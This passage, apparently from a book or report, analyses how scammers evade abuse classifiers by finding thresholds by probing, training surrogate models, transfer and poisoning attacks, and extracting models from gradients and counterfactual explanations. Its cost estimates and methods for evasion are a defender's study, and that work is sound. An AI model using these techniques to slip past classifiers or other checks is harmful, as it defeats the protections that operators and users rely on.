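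Some attacks reduce the number of blocked probes by making many more that pass. Salmani and colleagues describe one that makes about a million allowed probes for every 100 blocked ones. On X, which allows 2,400 posts a day and, by their estimate, suspends an account after five to ten violations, the blocked probes would use up about 10 accounts and the allowed ones about 400. Their own method balances these two burdens, and in some settings it reduced the total by up to 40%. Attackers have therefore become better at working from decisions alone since 2017, but these tests used standard image classifiers and don't show how hard it is to evade a platform that is watching for such attacks.

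An attacker who can't see a classifier's scores can still learn from its decisions, unless those are hidden too. Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, measured how much this feedback helps spammers, using two kinds of filter trained on messages that Hotmail users had labelled. Spammers who could send test messages got half of the blocked spam through by adding 30 innocent words, while those without feedback needed up to 150. When the words were typical of Reuters news reports, 112 were enough against one filter but the other required 735, and a spammer who saw no decisions couldn't tell which word list to use. The filters date from 2004 and are long obsolete, but hiding their decisions as well as their scores made the attack about five times as laborious without stopping it.

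### When hiding the threshold helps

Hiding the threshold protects best against someone who gets only one try. Suppose a scam earns $100 for each point of its score if it passes, and nothing if the marketplace blocks it. A scammer who knows that the threshold is 2 can earn almost $200 by scoring just below it. If the scammer knows only that the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 1 and 3, the best choice is a score of 1.5, which passes 75% of the time and earns $112.50 on average. Hiding the threshold therefore cuts expected earnings by 44%. That reduction lasts only until the scammer finds the threshold, and a scammer who expects to post hundreds of listings will gladly search for it first.

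Unreliable feedback also raises the scammer's costs. If one answer in five is wrong, perhaps because reviewers overrule the classifier, the seven-probe search has only a 21% chance of receiving seven correct answers. The scammer can post nine copies of each probe and use the majority answer, which raises that chance to about 87% and the average cost to about $158. These figures assume that errors are independent. Repeating a probe doesn't help if the same reviewer makes the same mistake about all nine copies. An operator that adds errors on purpose will also misjudge some honest listings.

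Secrecy protects even more when the attacker can't easily replace what they lose in each failed attempt. A fraudster who loses $10,000 each time a bank freezes a suspicious transfer would lose $35,000 in a halving search and $10,000 even in the most careful search. Many would rather stay far below any plausible threshold. The bank then gets most of its protection from the freeze, and secrecy makes the freeze harder to avoid.

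### Scores that pile up below the threshold

An operator can check whether scammers have learned its threshold by counting the listings that score just below and just above it. In the example, where the threshold is 2, 734 listings score between 1.8 and 1.9 on a normal day, 614 between 1.9 and 2, and 510 between 2 and 2.1. The counts fall smoothly because sellers who don't know the threshold have no reason to behave differently on either side of it. If 150 scammers learn it and tune their listings to score just under 2, the middle count rises to about 764 while the others barely change. Economists look for a similar pattern in tax returns, where reported incomes cluster around the point at which a higher rate begins.

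To run the test, the operator needs the original score of every listing, including those it blocked. It fits a smooth curve to the counts away from the threshold, uses the curve to predict the count just below the threshold, and compares that with the actual count. Chance alone would move a count of 614 by about 25 from day to day, so 150 extra listings stand out within a day. Fifty extra a day would take about a week to distinguish from chance. The operator should run the same comparison at a score where it takes no action, such as 1.5, because rounding or a feature with clustered values can produce an excess at any score.

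Honest sellers who adjust their listings can also cause a pile-up, so the operator also has to check the listings in it. Normally about 4% of the listings that score between 1.9 and 2 are scams. The 150 extra scams raise that share to 23%, and a reviewer who checks 100 of them at random would probably notice the increase.

A smooth count doesn't prove that the threshold is still secret. Scammers who know it may leave a wide margin, or be too few to show up. When a pile-up appears, the operator can lower the threshold to 1.9 and see whether a new pile-up forms just below it. If it does, the number of days it takes to appear measures how long the secret lasts. The test should be short because it blocks about 590 more honest listings a day. Raising the threshold would block fewer honest listings, but the scammers' listings would still pass, so they would have no reason to search for the new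 threshold.

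## Hiding the model and its training data from people who can train their own

An attacker searching for a threshold loses accounts and can leave a visible cluster of scores, because every probe goes through the operator's own classifier. They can avoid most of this by practising on a surrogate model they have trained or downloaded. They can score thousands of drafts on their own computer and submit only the most promising one, so the operator sees nothing until that draft arrives. Hiding the real model therefore protects the operator only to the extent that a surrogate is a poor substitute for it.

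### Why a rough copy can be good enough

Suppose a scammer collects a few thousand listings from the public site, labels them as scam or honest, and trains a classifier on them. The scammer has never seen the operator's model, but both models learned from the same kinds of goods and the same population of sellers. Both probably use price and wording, because those help separate scams from honest listings. The two models will therefore tend to draw the boundary between the classes in similar places.

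The two models will also tend to make similar mistakes. If hardly anyone has tried to sell fake vintage cameras on the site, neither set of training data contains many examples, and both models may give such a listing a low score. An input that fools one model often fools another, which researchers call transfer.

The surrogate doesn't have to be accurate to help the scammer. Suppose that scams' scores on the surrogate and on the operator's model both follow the curve N(3,1), with a correlation of *r* between them. If a scam scores *s* on the surrogate, its score on the operator's model follows a bell curve with mean 3 + *r*(*s* − 3) and standard deviation √(1 − *r*²). The operator's threshold is still 2, and the scammer keeps redrafting until a listing scores 1 on the surrogate. About one ordinary scam in 44 scores that low, and the discarded drafts waste only time.

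| Correlation between the two scores | Chance that the chosen listing passes |
|---|---|
| 0 | 16% |
| 0.2 | 27% |
| 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.8 | 84% |

A surrogate with a correlation of 0.5 accounts for only a quarter of the variation in the operator's scores, yet it triples the scammer's success rate. The calculation favors the scammer in one respect, because it treats the chosen listing as an ordinary scam that happened to score low. A scammer who edits a listing to lower its surrogate score will also exploit quirks of the surrogate that the operator's model doesn't have, so the correlation may be weakest among the listings the scammer wants to post.

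*Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018) identifies two main factors behind transfer: the target model's own vulnerability and the surrogate's complexity. The operator can affect only the first, because the attacker chooses the surrogate.

### A surrogate trained on 100 files

*Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017) compared an attacker who had full knowledge of a detector with one who had to train a surrogate. The experiment dates from 2013 and used detectors of malicious PDF files, each trained on 500 files. The detectors counted how often each of about 100 keywords occurred in a file's structure. The weaker attacker knew which keywords the detector counted and what type of model it was, but had neither the trained model nor its training data. To train the surrogate, this attacker collected 100 other files and labelled them with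 the detector's decisions. Both attackers could add keywords to a malicious file but not remove any, because removing them tends to corrupt the file.

The researchers set the threshold so that the detector flagged 0.5% of honest files. After adding only 5 to 10 keywords, the full-knowledge attacker almost always evaded the simplest detectors, which used a weighted sum of the counts. The attacker with a surrogate succeeded only slightly less often. Neural networks were harder for both attackers to evade at first, because small changes to a file often barely changed the score, so the attacker couldn't tell which changes would help. The networks became much easier to evade once the attackers also made their files resemble honest ones.

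Surrogates trained on the files' true labels did about as well as those trained on the detectors' decisions, because the detectors had classified nearly all the files correctly. An operator therefore can't rely on limiting probes to stop surrogates. The better a classifier is, the more its decisions match those of a competent person, and a scammer who already knows which listings are scams can label them without probing the classifier.

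But Biggio and colleagues gave their weaker attacker both the complete feature list and files from the same collection as the detector's training data. A scammer outside the marketplace would have to guess the features and find suitable data.

*Practical Evasion of a Learning-Based Classifier* tested attacks on PDFRATE, a deployed detector, and grouped attackers by how much they had learned about the classifier. Even simple attacks substantially lowered PDFRATE's scores and accuracy. The defence its designers proposed worked only against the exact attack they had anticipated.

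Attackers who can probe the real detector without penalty don't need a surrogate. *Automatically Evading Classifiers* (2016) used PDF detectors' scores to get versions of all 500 test files past them, and Dang and colleagues later showed that decisions alone were enough. A surrogate is worth building when probes are expensive, slow or likely to be noticed.

### 800 probes at Amazon and Google

An attacker may not even know what type of model the operator uses. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016) tested this situation in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, using commercial services from Amazon and Google that train a classifier on data a customer uploads. They uploaded a public collection of handwritten digits, and each service returned a classifier that read about 92% of unseen digits correctly. They then attacked those classifiers as outsiders would, seeing only the decisions.

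The researchers began with 100 images, used the classifier's decisions as labels and trained a surrogate. They used the surrogate to choose more images to submit, up to a total of 800 probes. They then altered 10,000 digits to fool the surrogate and sent them to the real classifiers. Amazon's classifier misread 96.19% of them and Google's misread 88.94%. With a refined method and 2,000 probes, Google's error rate rose to 97.72%. The researchers also tried retraining Google's classifier on altered digits, but it still misread 94.2% of a fresh batch.

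It is easy to read too much into these figures, which are among the most striking in the literature. The researchers trained the classifiers themselves, with almost no customisation, and neither company was using them to stop abuse. Amazon had disclosed in its documentation that its service used logistic regression, which is especially vulnerable to attacks developed on another model. The alterations were also large, with each pixel allowed to change by up to 30% of the range from black to white. An attack counted as a success if the classifier gave any wrong digit.

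In another part of the study, Papernot and colleagues altered digits to fool one type of model and tried them on another. Decision trees misread between 47% and 89% of these digits, while a neural network misread between 1% and 38%. Hiding the type of model could therefore hinder an attacker who guesses badly. The protection is weak, though, because only a few types are popular and an attacker can train a surrogate of each.

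### Which missing knowledge hurts the attacker

Experiments that withhold one kind of knowledge at a time from the attacker are more useful to an operator choosing what to hide. In *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?*, Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018) varied how much the attacker knew about the features, the learning algorithm and the training examples. They also varied which features the attacker could change, which they call leverage.

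One experiment again used handwritten digits, but the attacker had to make a neural network read each digit as a particular wrong one. Another tested a different kind of attack, called poisoning, on a detector of malicious Android apps. The attacker plants harmless-looking examples in the data that the operator will train on, choosing them so that the retrained detector will pass one particular malicious app. In both experiments, the attacker prepared the attack on a surrogate. The table compares how often the attack worked on the surrogate with how often it worked on the real model if the attacker launched every attempt.

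| What the attacker lacked | Digits: surrogate | Digits: real model | Apps: surrogate | Apps: real model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80% | 80% | 50% | 50% |
| Some features (32% of the pixels; 40% of the app features) | 67% | 3% | 77% | 13% |
| Most features (62%; 80%) | 86% | 7% | 79% | 5% |
| The exact model (network half as wide; different training method) | 82% | 20% | 42% | 42% |
| Some training examples (30%; 90%) | 93% | 18% | 69% | 27% |

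Missing features weakened the attack most in both experiments, and the attacker had no warning of this. An attacker who lacked most of the pixels saw 86% of the altered digits fool the surrogate, but only 7% fooled the real network.

This can happen in the version of the marketplace with two features, the discount and whether the account is new. There, a phone from an old account passes at any price above zero. Suppose the site doesn't display account ages and the scammer leaves them out of the surrogate. If most of the listings the surrogate learned from came from old accounts, it will give a phone at a third of the usual price a safe score of about 1. The scammer then posts that phone from a new account, which adds 1.3 to the real score, and the marketplace blocks it.

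Keeping training examples secret also looked very effective in the digit experiment, where withholding 30% of them cut the attacker's success from 80% to 18%. Suciu and colleagues point out that this conflicts with earlier work, in which more than 80% of attacks still succeeded without the original data. They think the earlier attackers copied the model more closely because they chose their training examples systematically rather than at random. If so, secrecy mainly hindered an attacker who couldn't probe the model effectively. The digit attack was also harder than most evasion, because a scammer facing a classifier that answers only "scam" or "honest" has just one wrong answer to aim for.

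In a third experiment, which used poisoning against a neural network that recognised everyday objects and animals in photographs, secrecy gave almost no benefit. With full knowledge the attack could succeed 74% of the time, and withholding features, details of the network or training examples left that figure between 67% and 76%. Suciu and colleagues conclude that hiding features is the most promising form of secrecy for a linear classifier such as the app detector, while hiding training examples gave limited protection. Their results show that an operator can't judge the value of a secret from how well attacks work on a surrogate, but they don't support one ranking of secrets for every type of model.

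### Hiding whether a model has a defence

An operator can also train a model to resist altered inputs and not disclose that it has done so. Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026) measured how much keeping this secret helps in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*. They ran nine published attacks on 181 image classifiers, 92 undefended and 89 defended. The attacker made barely visible changes to an image until the image fooled a surrogate model, then sent it to the target without probing the target first. CIFAR-10 contains small images in 10 classes, and ImageNet contains larger images in 1,000 classes.

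The table gives the share of images that the targets misclassified, averaged over the nine attacks.

| Images | Target | No attack | Attack built on an undefended surrogate | Attack built on a defended surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Undefended | 6.0% | 77.4% | 25.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | Defended | 12.3% | 14.8% | 20.4% |
| ImageNet | Undefended | 24.2% | 57.4% | 31.3% |
| ImageNet | Defended | 28.3% | 30.0% | 32.3% |

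Attackers do best when the surrogate matches the target. Against defended CIFAR-10 models, a defended surrogate added 8.1 percentage points to the error rate, while an undefended one added only 2.5. The surrogate didn't need the same defence as the target, and more robust surrogates were no better overall than less robust ones. An attacker therefore gains from learning that a model has a defence, even without learning which defence it uses.

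Fenaux and colleagues calculated that the attacker gained an average of only 0.46 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.33 on ImageNet from being told. Those averages exclude attacks with zero gain. Over all nine attacks, they would be about 0.25 and 0.22. If the attacker can also pick the best attack for the situation, the gain is 0.18 points on ImageNet and zero on CIFAR-10.

The two findings are consistent because an attacker who hasn't been told the operator's choice can usually guess it. Fenaux and colleagues compare a game in which both sides choose in secret with one in which the operator announces its choice and the attacker responds. In both games the attacker understands the operator's incentives. For one of the better attacks, the error rates on ImageNet were as follows.

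| | Undefended target | Defended target |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended surrogate | 58.16% | 30.01% |
| Defended surrogate | 34.84% | 36.41% |

An operator that must announce whether its model is defended will defend it and accept an error rate of 36.41%, because the rate for an undefended model would be 58.16%. If it can keep the choice secret, it can use an undefended model 21.53% of the time. The error rate is then 36.07% whichever surrogate the attacker uses, an improvement of 0.34 points. Secrecy can't improve it much more, because an undefended model does so badly against an undefended surrogate that the operator can seldom risk using one. The attacker can work this out too, and builds on a defended surrogate about 95% of the time without being told the operator's choice.

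For the same attack on CIFAR-10, the operator does better with a defended model whichever surrogate the attacker uses. The attacker can therefore predict with certainty that the operator will choose a defended model, so announcing that choice tells the attacker nothing new.

The game leaves out honest inputs, so it may understate the secret's value. On unaltered CIFAR-10 images, the defended models made about twice as many errors as the undefended ones. Going by the averages, if fewer than about 10% of inputs were attacks and all errors were equally harmful, an undefended model would make fewer errors overall, even against an attacker who knew it was undefended. Missing an attack usually does more harm than blocking an honest input, but once honest inputs are counted, an attacker can't be sure that a sensible operator will have a defence. If the attacker thinks defended and undefended models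 are equally likely on CIFAR-10, attacks built on an undefended surrogate give an average error rate of 46.1%. Knowing in advance whether the model was defended would raise that by 2.8 points, to 48.9%.

Even that is much smaller than the effect of the defence. Against a matching surrogate, defending a CIFAR-10 model cuts its error rate from 77.4% to 20.4%. An operator with a limited budget would gain far more from defending its model than from hiding whether the model is defended. These results are for tiny alterations to images, and nobody has run the same comparison on scam listings.

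Fenaux and colleagues also found that researchers had commonly tested attacks using only undefended surrogates. Against defended CIFAR-10 models, the best attack added 4.6 percentage points to the error rate with an undefended surrogate and 17.2 with a defended one. An operator that relied on the usual tests would have seen only about a quarter of the added error that an attacker could cause.

### What a surrogate costs a scammer

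A scammer needs labelled examples, some computing time and a few accounts for checking the result. The estimates below assume that an account still costs $5 and that someone will label listings for $15 an hour, at 30 seconds each. The number of examples is in the range that worked in the experiments, though marketplace listings could well need more.

| How the scammer gets labels | Labelling | Accounts lost | Total |
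|---|---|---|---|
| Send 800 probes, half of which the marketplace blocks | $0 | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Label 1,000 public listings by hand, then check with 20 probes | $125 | $50 | $175 |
| Adapt a downloaded model with 100 labelled listings, then check with 20 probes | $12.50 | $50 | $62.50 |

Computing adds little to the cost. An ordinary laptop can train a small classifier of short texts, and adapting a larger model for three hours on a processor rented at $3 an hour would cost $9. A professional scammer who has already posted 1,000 scams may not need to buy labels, because they have a record of which ones the marketplace blocked.

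Starting from a downloaded model is cheap because somebody else has paid for most of the training. An open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, may already distinguish an ordinary sales description from an evasive one, so attackers need fewer examples to train it for the marketplace's task. Public datasets save them the cost of collecting and labelling data. The attackers in Fenaux's experiments used models from public repositories, trained on the same public images as their targets, and didn't have to send any probes. An operator that builds its classifier on a popular open-weight model puts attackers in a similar position, because they can start from the same model.

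Whether the expense is worthwhile depends on how well the surrogate works. If its scores have a correlation of 0.5 with the operator's, half the listings pass, and the scammer loses $5 in accounts for each success instead of about $26. The $175 surrogate then pays for itself after about nine successful scams and the $2,000 one after about 95. Even at a correlation of 0.2, the loss falls to about $13.50 and the cheaper surrogate pays for itself after 14. The expense will therefore deter someone who only wants to sell one fake phone, but not a professional.

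Making accounts more expensive changes which surrogate the scammer builds. If each account costs $200, building a surrogate from 800 probes costs $80,000, while building one from labelled public listings and checking it with 20 probes costs $2,125. An ordinary scammer would lose about $1,060 for each success and a scammer with the $2,125 surrogate would lose $200, so that surrogate pays for itself after three successful scams. The higher price still protects buyers from any scam that earns less than $200, but it doesn't keep the model secret, because most of the copying is done by labelling public listings, which requires no accounts.

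### The Proofpoint case

The best-known case of outsiders copying a deployed filter involved Proofpoint's email filter, which wrote its scores into message headers, the technical lines that email programs normally hide but any recipient can open. In 2019 security researchers collected those scores and used them to train a copy of the classifier. They could then study the copy to learn which features of an email raised or lowered its score.

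The public catalogue of software flaws lists the problem as CVE-2019-20634. According to its entry, an attacker could use what the copy revealed to write malicious emails that received better scores. The entry is not evidence that criminals have done this.

Proofpoint kept its model and training data secret, but the researchers could train their own model without them because every scored email gave them a labelled example. An operator can easily prevent this by removing the scores from anything that leaves its servers, though attackers can then use decisions and public data instead.

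### What secret training data protects

Secrecy protects some kinds of information in training data much better than others, though operators often give the same reason for hiding their data as for hiding their model.

Hiding a model and its training data gives only modest protection against a good surrogate when attackers can gather similar data. Papernot and colleagues trained five models of each type on non-overlapping sets of 10,000 digit images. Between logistic regression models, more than 94% of the altered images that fooled one also fooled another. Between neural networks, at least 49% did. Collecting more data helped the poisoners of the Android detector. Attackers who had none of the detector's training apps could have succeeded 24% of the time with about 8,500 apps of their own and 39% with about 44,000, compared with 50% for an attacker with full knowledge.

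The marketplace's honest listings are public, so hiding them achieves little. Its scams are harder to collect, because the operator blocks most of them before anyone else sees them. The scarcest information is in the labels. If a buyer pays for a phone that never arrives and complains privately, the operator learns that a normal-looking listing was a scam. An outsider who labels the same listing by eye will probably call it honest, and the surrogate will learn the mistake. Secrecy protects the operator most when its data contains information that a careful observer couldn't supply.

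Hiding the data can also hinder poisoning. Suciu and colleagues found that their planted examples often depended on particular genuine examples nearby in the training data, and stopped working when those genuine examples were missing. An attacker who can't see the data doesn't know which examples to build on. But the researchers left open how an operator would identify the examples worth hiding, and the experiment with photographs suggests that hiding them would barely weaken some attacks.

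Privacy is a stronger reason for secrecy than either of these. The marketplace's data may include names, device identifiers and complaints from people who lost money, and releasing it would harm those people even if no scammer read it. A published model can also reveal details of the records it was trained on, so privacy may justify hiding the weights as well. It doesn't justify refusing to describe the data in general terms, because the operator could say how many listings it used, which years they came from and who labelled them without identifying anyone.

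A surrogate can't learn a list of known bad items. Suppose the marketplace keeps a list of photos from past scams and blocks any listing that reuses one. Knowing that one photo is on the list barely helps predict whether another is. A scammer with 200 stolen photos, 60 of them on the list, has to post each one to find out, and loses 60 accounts, or $300. With a leaked copy of the list, the scammer could discard those 60 without posting them. When a wrong guess may lead to a police report, as with images of child abuse, hardly anyone would test items one at a time. The list does nothing against a new photo, though, and attackers can study the software that compares photos as easily as any other model.

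### What a surrogate cannot supply

Once surrogates are easy to train, the operator's remaining advantage is information that attackers can't reproduce from outside. The marketplace may know that 40 accounts share one device or that a bank has reversed the seller's last three payments. Suciu and colleagues note that companies selling security software commonly mix undisclosed features like these with familiar ones. Their results support the practice, at least while the features stay hidden. But a scammer who posts the same listing from two accounts and gets two different decisions learns that something about the accounts matters, and can start testing what it is.

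Features that the attacker can't change protect the operator even if the attacker knows about them. When Suciu and colleagues gave the digit attacker full knowledge of the network but ignored changes outside 18% of the image, success fell from 80% to 4%. When the attacker could change 62% of the image, success returned to 80%. Full-knowledge attackers also struggled to poison a system that uses Twitter posts and public database entries to predict which software flaws criminals will exploit. They could write posts but couldn't alter the databases, and they succeeded 6% of the time. Against a predictor of data breaches, they succeeded 5% of the time when they could influence only a few of its features and 63% when they could influence more.

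This gives the marketplace a reason to sort features by how hard they are to fake before deciding which to hide. Scammers can easily change the wording of a description, so its value as a feature depends heavily on their not knowing which words count, and they can learn much of that by training a surrogate on public listings. A record of completed sales to buyers who did not complain is hard to fake even if scammers know it counts.

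## Hiding decisions and reasons from the people judged

If scammers can't fake a record of completed sales, telling a blocked seller that the lack of one counted against them would help scammers little. Other reasons would help them more, and the marketplace may prefer to give no reasons at all. But the decision affects the seller, who will want to know what happened and why. The table shows how much the marketplace could tell the seller of the suspicious phone, from least to most.

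| What the operator does | What a scammer learns | What an honest seller can do |
|---|---|---|
| Pushes the listing out of buyers' sight and says nothing | Nothing directly, though the lack of buyers is a clue | Nothing, unless they become suspicious |
| Announces a week's decisions together | Which side of the threshold each listing fell on, up to a week late | Appeal, up to a week late |
| Announces each decision at once | The same, in time for the next probe | Appeal, without knowing what to answer |
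| Names the rule: "suspected fraud" | Which of the operator's checks caught the listing | Send relevant evidence, such as a receipt |
| Names the features: "low price, new account" | What to change | Correct a mistake or explain the price |
| Names a change that would reverse the decision: "allowed at 44% of the usual price" | Roughly where the boundary lies | Make the change, if they can |

### Silent decisions

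Hiding a listing without telling the seller works only until the seller notices, and scammers can infer it sooner than honest sellers whose listings were hidden by mistake. Suppose a phone that buyers can see gets three messages a day on average. If messages arrive at random, about 5% of visible phones get none on their first day. A scammer who knows that the marketplace catches 84% of scams can therefore be 99% sure, after one day without a message, that the listing is hidden. An honest seller starts with a 2.28% chance of being hidden by mistake. Even if they know all these rates, a day without messages raises their estimate to only 32%.

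Hiding the decision works better for goods that sell slowly. If a listing gets one message every five days, the scammer needs 15 days of silence to be equally sure, and a seven-probe search for the threshold takes more than three months.

A professional scammer can check whether a listing is hidden by looking for it from a second account, without waiting for buyers. If hiding a listing doesn't close the seller's account, the scammer can post all seven probes from one account and check them from another. That costs $10, while the average is $17.50 if the marketplace blocks listings openly and closes the account each time. The operator can make checking harder by showing the hidden listing to anyone who searches for its exact title while leaving it out of ordinary results. It can also treat repeated visits from the same account as a sign that one person controls both accounts. Without measures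 like these, hiding listings without telling the seller can make the threshold cheaper to find than blocking them openly.

### Decisions in weekly batches

Online game companies often ban cheaters in waves, so that cheaters can't easily tell which change to their software gave them away. A marketplace could do the same by acting on each week's listings on Sunday. The halving search would then take seven weeks, but a scammer could instead post 127 probes at once and have the answer on the first Sunday for about $318.

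The marketplace catches 841 scams a day, and the delay would keep each one up for three and a half days on average, so at any moment buyers could see about 2,940 scams that the classifier had already identified. A game company may accept a few more days of cheating to confuse cheaters, but buyers who lose money during the delay are unlikely to think it worthwhile.

The operator could instead hide the listings immediately and tell the sellers on Sunday. That protects buyers, but at any moment about 7,900 honest listings would be hidden without their sellers' knowledge. A scammer who checks from a second account would also find out long before Sunday.

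### Rules and features

If the marketplace announces only its decision, an honest seller can appeal but can say little more than "please look again". If it also names the rule, a seller accused of fraud can send a receipt, and one accused of selling counterfeits can send proof that the phone is genuine. A scammer learns which part of the defence to work on, which is useful if the marketplace runs separate checks for fraud, counterfeits and stolen goods. But the rules are usually public, and scammers generally know which one they are breaking, so naming the rule seems to help honest sellers much more than attackers.

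Naming features is riskier, because a surrogate that lacks them often fails against the real model. A scammer whose surrogate ignores account age can correct that after reading "new account" in a single notice. Limiting how many explanations each person can get will slow down someone trying to work out the weights, but it won't keep the feature names secret, because one scammer can read a name and pass it on.

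The operator can choose which features to name. If a low price and a lack of completed sales both counted against the phone, the marketplace could name the sales record and invite the seller to verify their identity, which an honest seller can do but a scammer finds expensive. This only works if the named feature affected the decision. A false reason would lead honest sellers to fix the wrong thing, as often happens already when they have to guess.

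### How one explanation can reveal a model

Researchers have measured leakage mostly for numerical explanations. One kind is a gradient, which lists how fast the score changes as each feature changes. For the two-feature marketplace, the gradient is 3 for the discount and 1.3 for being a new account, which are the model's weights.

A scammer who sees only scores needs 21 probes to find the weights and the constant of a linear model with 20 features. If the scammer also receives a gradient, one probe is enough, because the gradient gives every weight and the score of the probed listing then gives the constant.

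*Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (Milli, Schmidt and colleagues, 2018) showed that a similar method works on a neural network with one hidden layer. Each unit in that layer is either on or off for a given input. While the pattern of on and off stays the same, the network behaves like a linear model and its gradient doesn't change. The attacker uses binary search along a straight line through the possible inputs to find a point where the gradient jumps, which means a unit has switched. The difference between the gradients on either side gives that unit's weights, apart from their sign. The attacker repeats this for every unit, then solves a set of equations to find the signs.

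The number of gradients an attacker needs grows slightly faster than the number of hidden units and doesn't depend on how many features the model has. Without gradients, the attacker needs more probes, by a factor of roughly the number of features. The proof assumes that no unit's weights are a linear combination of the others'.

Milli and colleagues also trained copies of larger image classifiers, with and without gradients.

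| Classifier | Probes with gradients | Probes without |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, one layer | 1 | 784 in theory, about 1,000 in the test |
| Handwritten digits, convolutional network | 10 | 1,000 |
| Small photographs, the same kind of network | 100 | 10,000 |

For two deeper networks, VGG11 and ResNet-18, gradients reduced the number of probes needed by only a factor of ten. Averaging each gradient over slightly altered copies of the image, a common way to make the resulting picture clearer to people, gave practically no protection. The attacker didn't need real images. A copy of the digit network trained on 10 probes of random noise and their gradients reached 84% accuracy, while one trained on 10,000 noise probes without gradients reached 71%.

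A gradient for one of these digit images contains 784 numbers, one for each pixel, so it unsurprisingly reveals as much about the model as many ordinary answers. No marketplace would send a blocked seller anything like a gradient, so the results matter more to companies that sell access to a model and return a heat map with each answer.

### What would have changed the answer

A counterfactual explanation describes a similar input that would have received a different decision. For the phone, the explanation might be that the marketplace would have allowed the same listing at 44% of the usual price. The seller can act on this, but it also lets a scammer learn from one answer what took seven probes at different prices to find.

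*From Counterfactuals to Trees* and two other studies show how much counterfactuals can reveal about a model. *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* (Otto, Kurtz and colleagues, 2026) proves that a single counterfactual can be enough to recover a linear classifier exactly, provided it is the nearest input on the decision boundary by straight-line distance. The shortest path to a flat boundary is perpendicular to it, so the direction from the original input to the counterfactual reveals the relative size of every weight. Because the counterfactual lies on the boundary, it also reveals the threshold.

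For the phone, the nearest such point has a discount 8.4 percentage points smaller and a "new account" value of 0.96 instead of 1. These two changes are in the same ratio as the weights, 3 to 1.3. But a seller can't have an account that is 96% new, so the advice would be useless. If the operator instead measures distance by adding up the changes to each feature, the nearest input usually differs in only one feature, such as the price. Otto and colleagues show that the attacker then needs up to 21 counterfactuals for a model with 20 features. Simple advice that a person can follow therefore reveals less of the model each time.

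Some operators leave a safety margin so that a seller who follows the advice doesn't fail because of a small later change. With such a margin, the attacker in the 20-feature case needs up to 21 counterfactuals and 21 ordinary decisions, which is twice as many answers but still few.

*From Counterfactuals to Trees* (Khouna, Ferry and Vidal, 2025) extended exact copying to decision trees and random forests, which combine many trees. A tree divides the space of possible inputs into boxes and gives every input in a box the same decision. The attacker queries the centre of a region, and the nearest counterfactual reveals a feature and the value at which the decision changes. The attacker splits the region there and repeats the process on both pieces until every input in each piece gets the same decision. In the paper's tests, this took orders of magnitude fewer probes than the earlier exact method,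 though the number needed in the worst case still grows very quickly with the number of features.

The attack assumes that the operator will find the nearest counterfactual inside any region the attacker names. A seller asking why the marketplace blocked a phone listing can't name a region, so the result is a warning about explanation services rather than ordinary notices.

An attacker can also train a surrogate model on the explanations they receive. Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs (2020), in *Model extraction from counterfactual explanations*, did this with models that predicted income, reoffending and credit card default. Each probe yielded two labelled examples, the original input and its counterfactual, on opposite sides of the decision boundary. The copies matched the originals on about 90% or more of test cases in all three datasets after 250 probes, and on 93% to 98% after 1,000. When the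 attacker knew nothing about the data and submitted random inputs, the copy of the income model matched the original on about 85% of cases.

The comparison with ordinary copying overstates how much counterfactuals help the attacker. Without counterfactuals, 8,059 probes produced a copy of the income model that agreed with it 81% of the time. That copy was 76% accurate, about the same as a model that predicts a low income for everybody, because roughly three-quarters of the people in the data have a low income. A more careful attacker would have balanced the examples and probably made a better copy, even without explanations.

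Making counterfactuals less exact doesn't necessarily help the operator. When Khouna and colleagues repeated this kind of surrogate attack on tree-based models, approximate counterfactuals produced better copies than exact ones, probably because the approximate ones were more varied.

### What explanations would cost a scammer

Nearly all these attackers could ask about any input they liked and receive an explanation every time. Suppose instead that the marketplace explains only its blocks, and each block still costs the scammer a $5 account. Collecting 250 counterfactuals would cost $1,250. Just 21, costing $105, might reveal a linear model with 20 features if the scammer can set every feature exactly. A surrogate trained on hand-labelled public listings costs $175. Detailed explanations would therefore help a scammer mostly by revealing things that public listings don't show, such as the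 importance of account age.

A bank is much better protected if it explains refusals only to applicants with a verified identity. If each false identity costs $200, an attacker would pay $4,200 for 21 explanations, and the bank would probably notice applications that keep failing in slightly different ways.

*SoK* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026) reviewed 25 studies and found that no type of explanation was dangerous in every setting and no defence worked in every setting. It also points out that some attackers can build their own explanations from the operator's decisions or from a surrogate model. Switching off the operator's explanations removes one source of leakage but doesn't stop these attackers.

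Their review also covers harm to privacy. In a test on recordings of brain activity, attackers correctly guessed whether a record was in the training data 58% of the time without counterfactuals and 77% of the time with them. In several other tests, similar attacks did little better than chance. An explanation can also reveal private details about the person it describes. In one attack, someone studied how a service's explanations related to their own inputs, then used another customer's explanation to reconstruct that customer's data. An operator should therefore treat a detailed reason as personal information and send it only to the person it concerns.

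### What appeals reveal

An operator that hides its decisions from users avoids the expense of appeals but also loses the corrections they bring. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which regulates online platforms, gives users the right to contest moderation decisions, including decisions to make a post less visible. According to the European Commission, users have contested 165 million decisions through platforms' own complaint systems, and the platforms reversed 30% of them. *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) reports nearly 50 million reversals by 17 February 2026.

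The share was higher in the second half of 2025, when the very large platforms that disclosed outcomes wholly or partly reversed 17.7 million of 45.3 million decisions, or 39.1%, according to Maynard's tally of their reports in *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*. The platforms supplied the figures, and TikTok, Meta and Google account for most of the total.

These percentages don't mean that 30% or 39% of all decisions were wrong, because people who appeal are not a random sample. In the marketplace, suppose 20% of blocked honest sellers appeal and reviewers always reach the right answer. If 5% of blocked scammers also appeal, the marketplace reverses 91% of appealed decisions. If half of the blocked scammers appeal, it reverses only 52%, even though the classifier is equally good in both cases. A platform may also reverse a correct decision because a reviewer is lenient or hurried.

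The number of reversals is more informative than the percentage. Under these assumptions, notices lead to 450 corrections a day. Each one restores an honest listing and gives the operator a labelled example of its classifier's mistakes. If the operator sent no notices, it would lose nearly all of these corrections. Another 1,800 honest sellers a day don't appeal, so even a well-run appeals system misses most errors.

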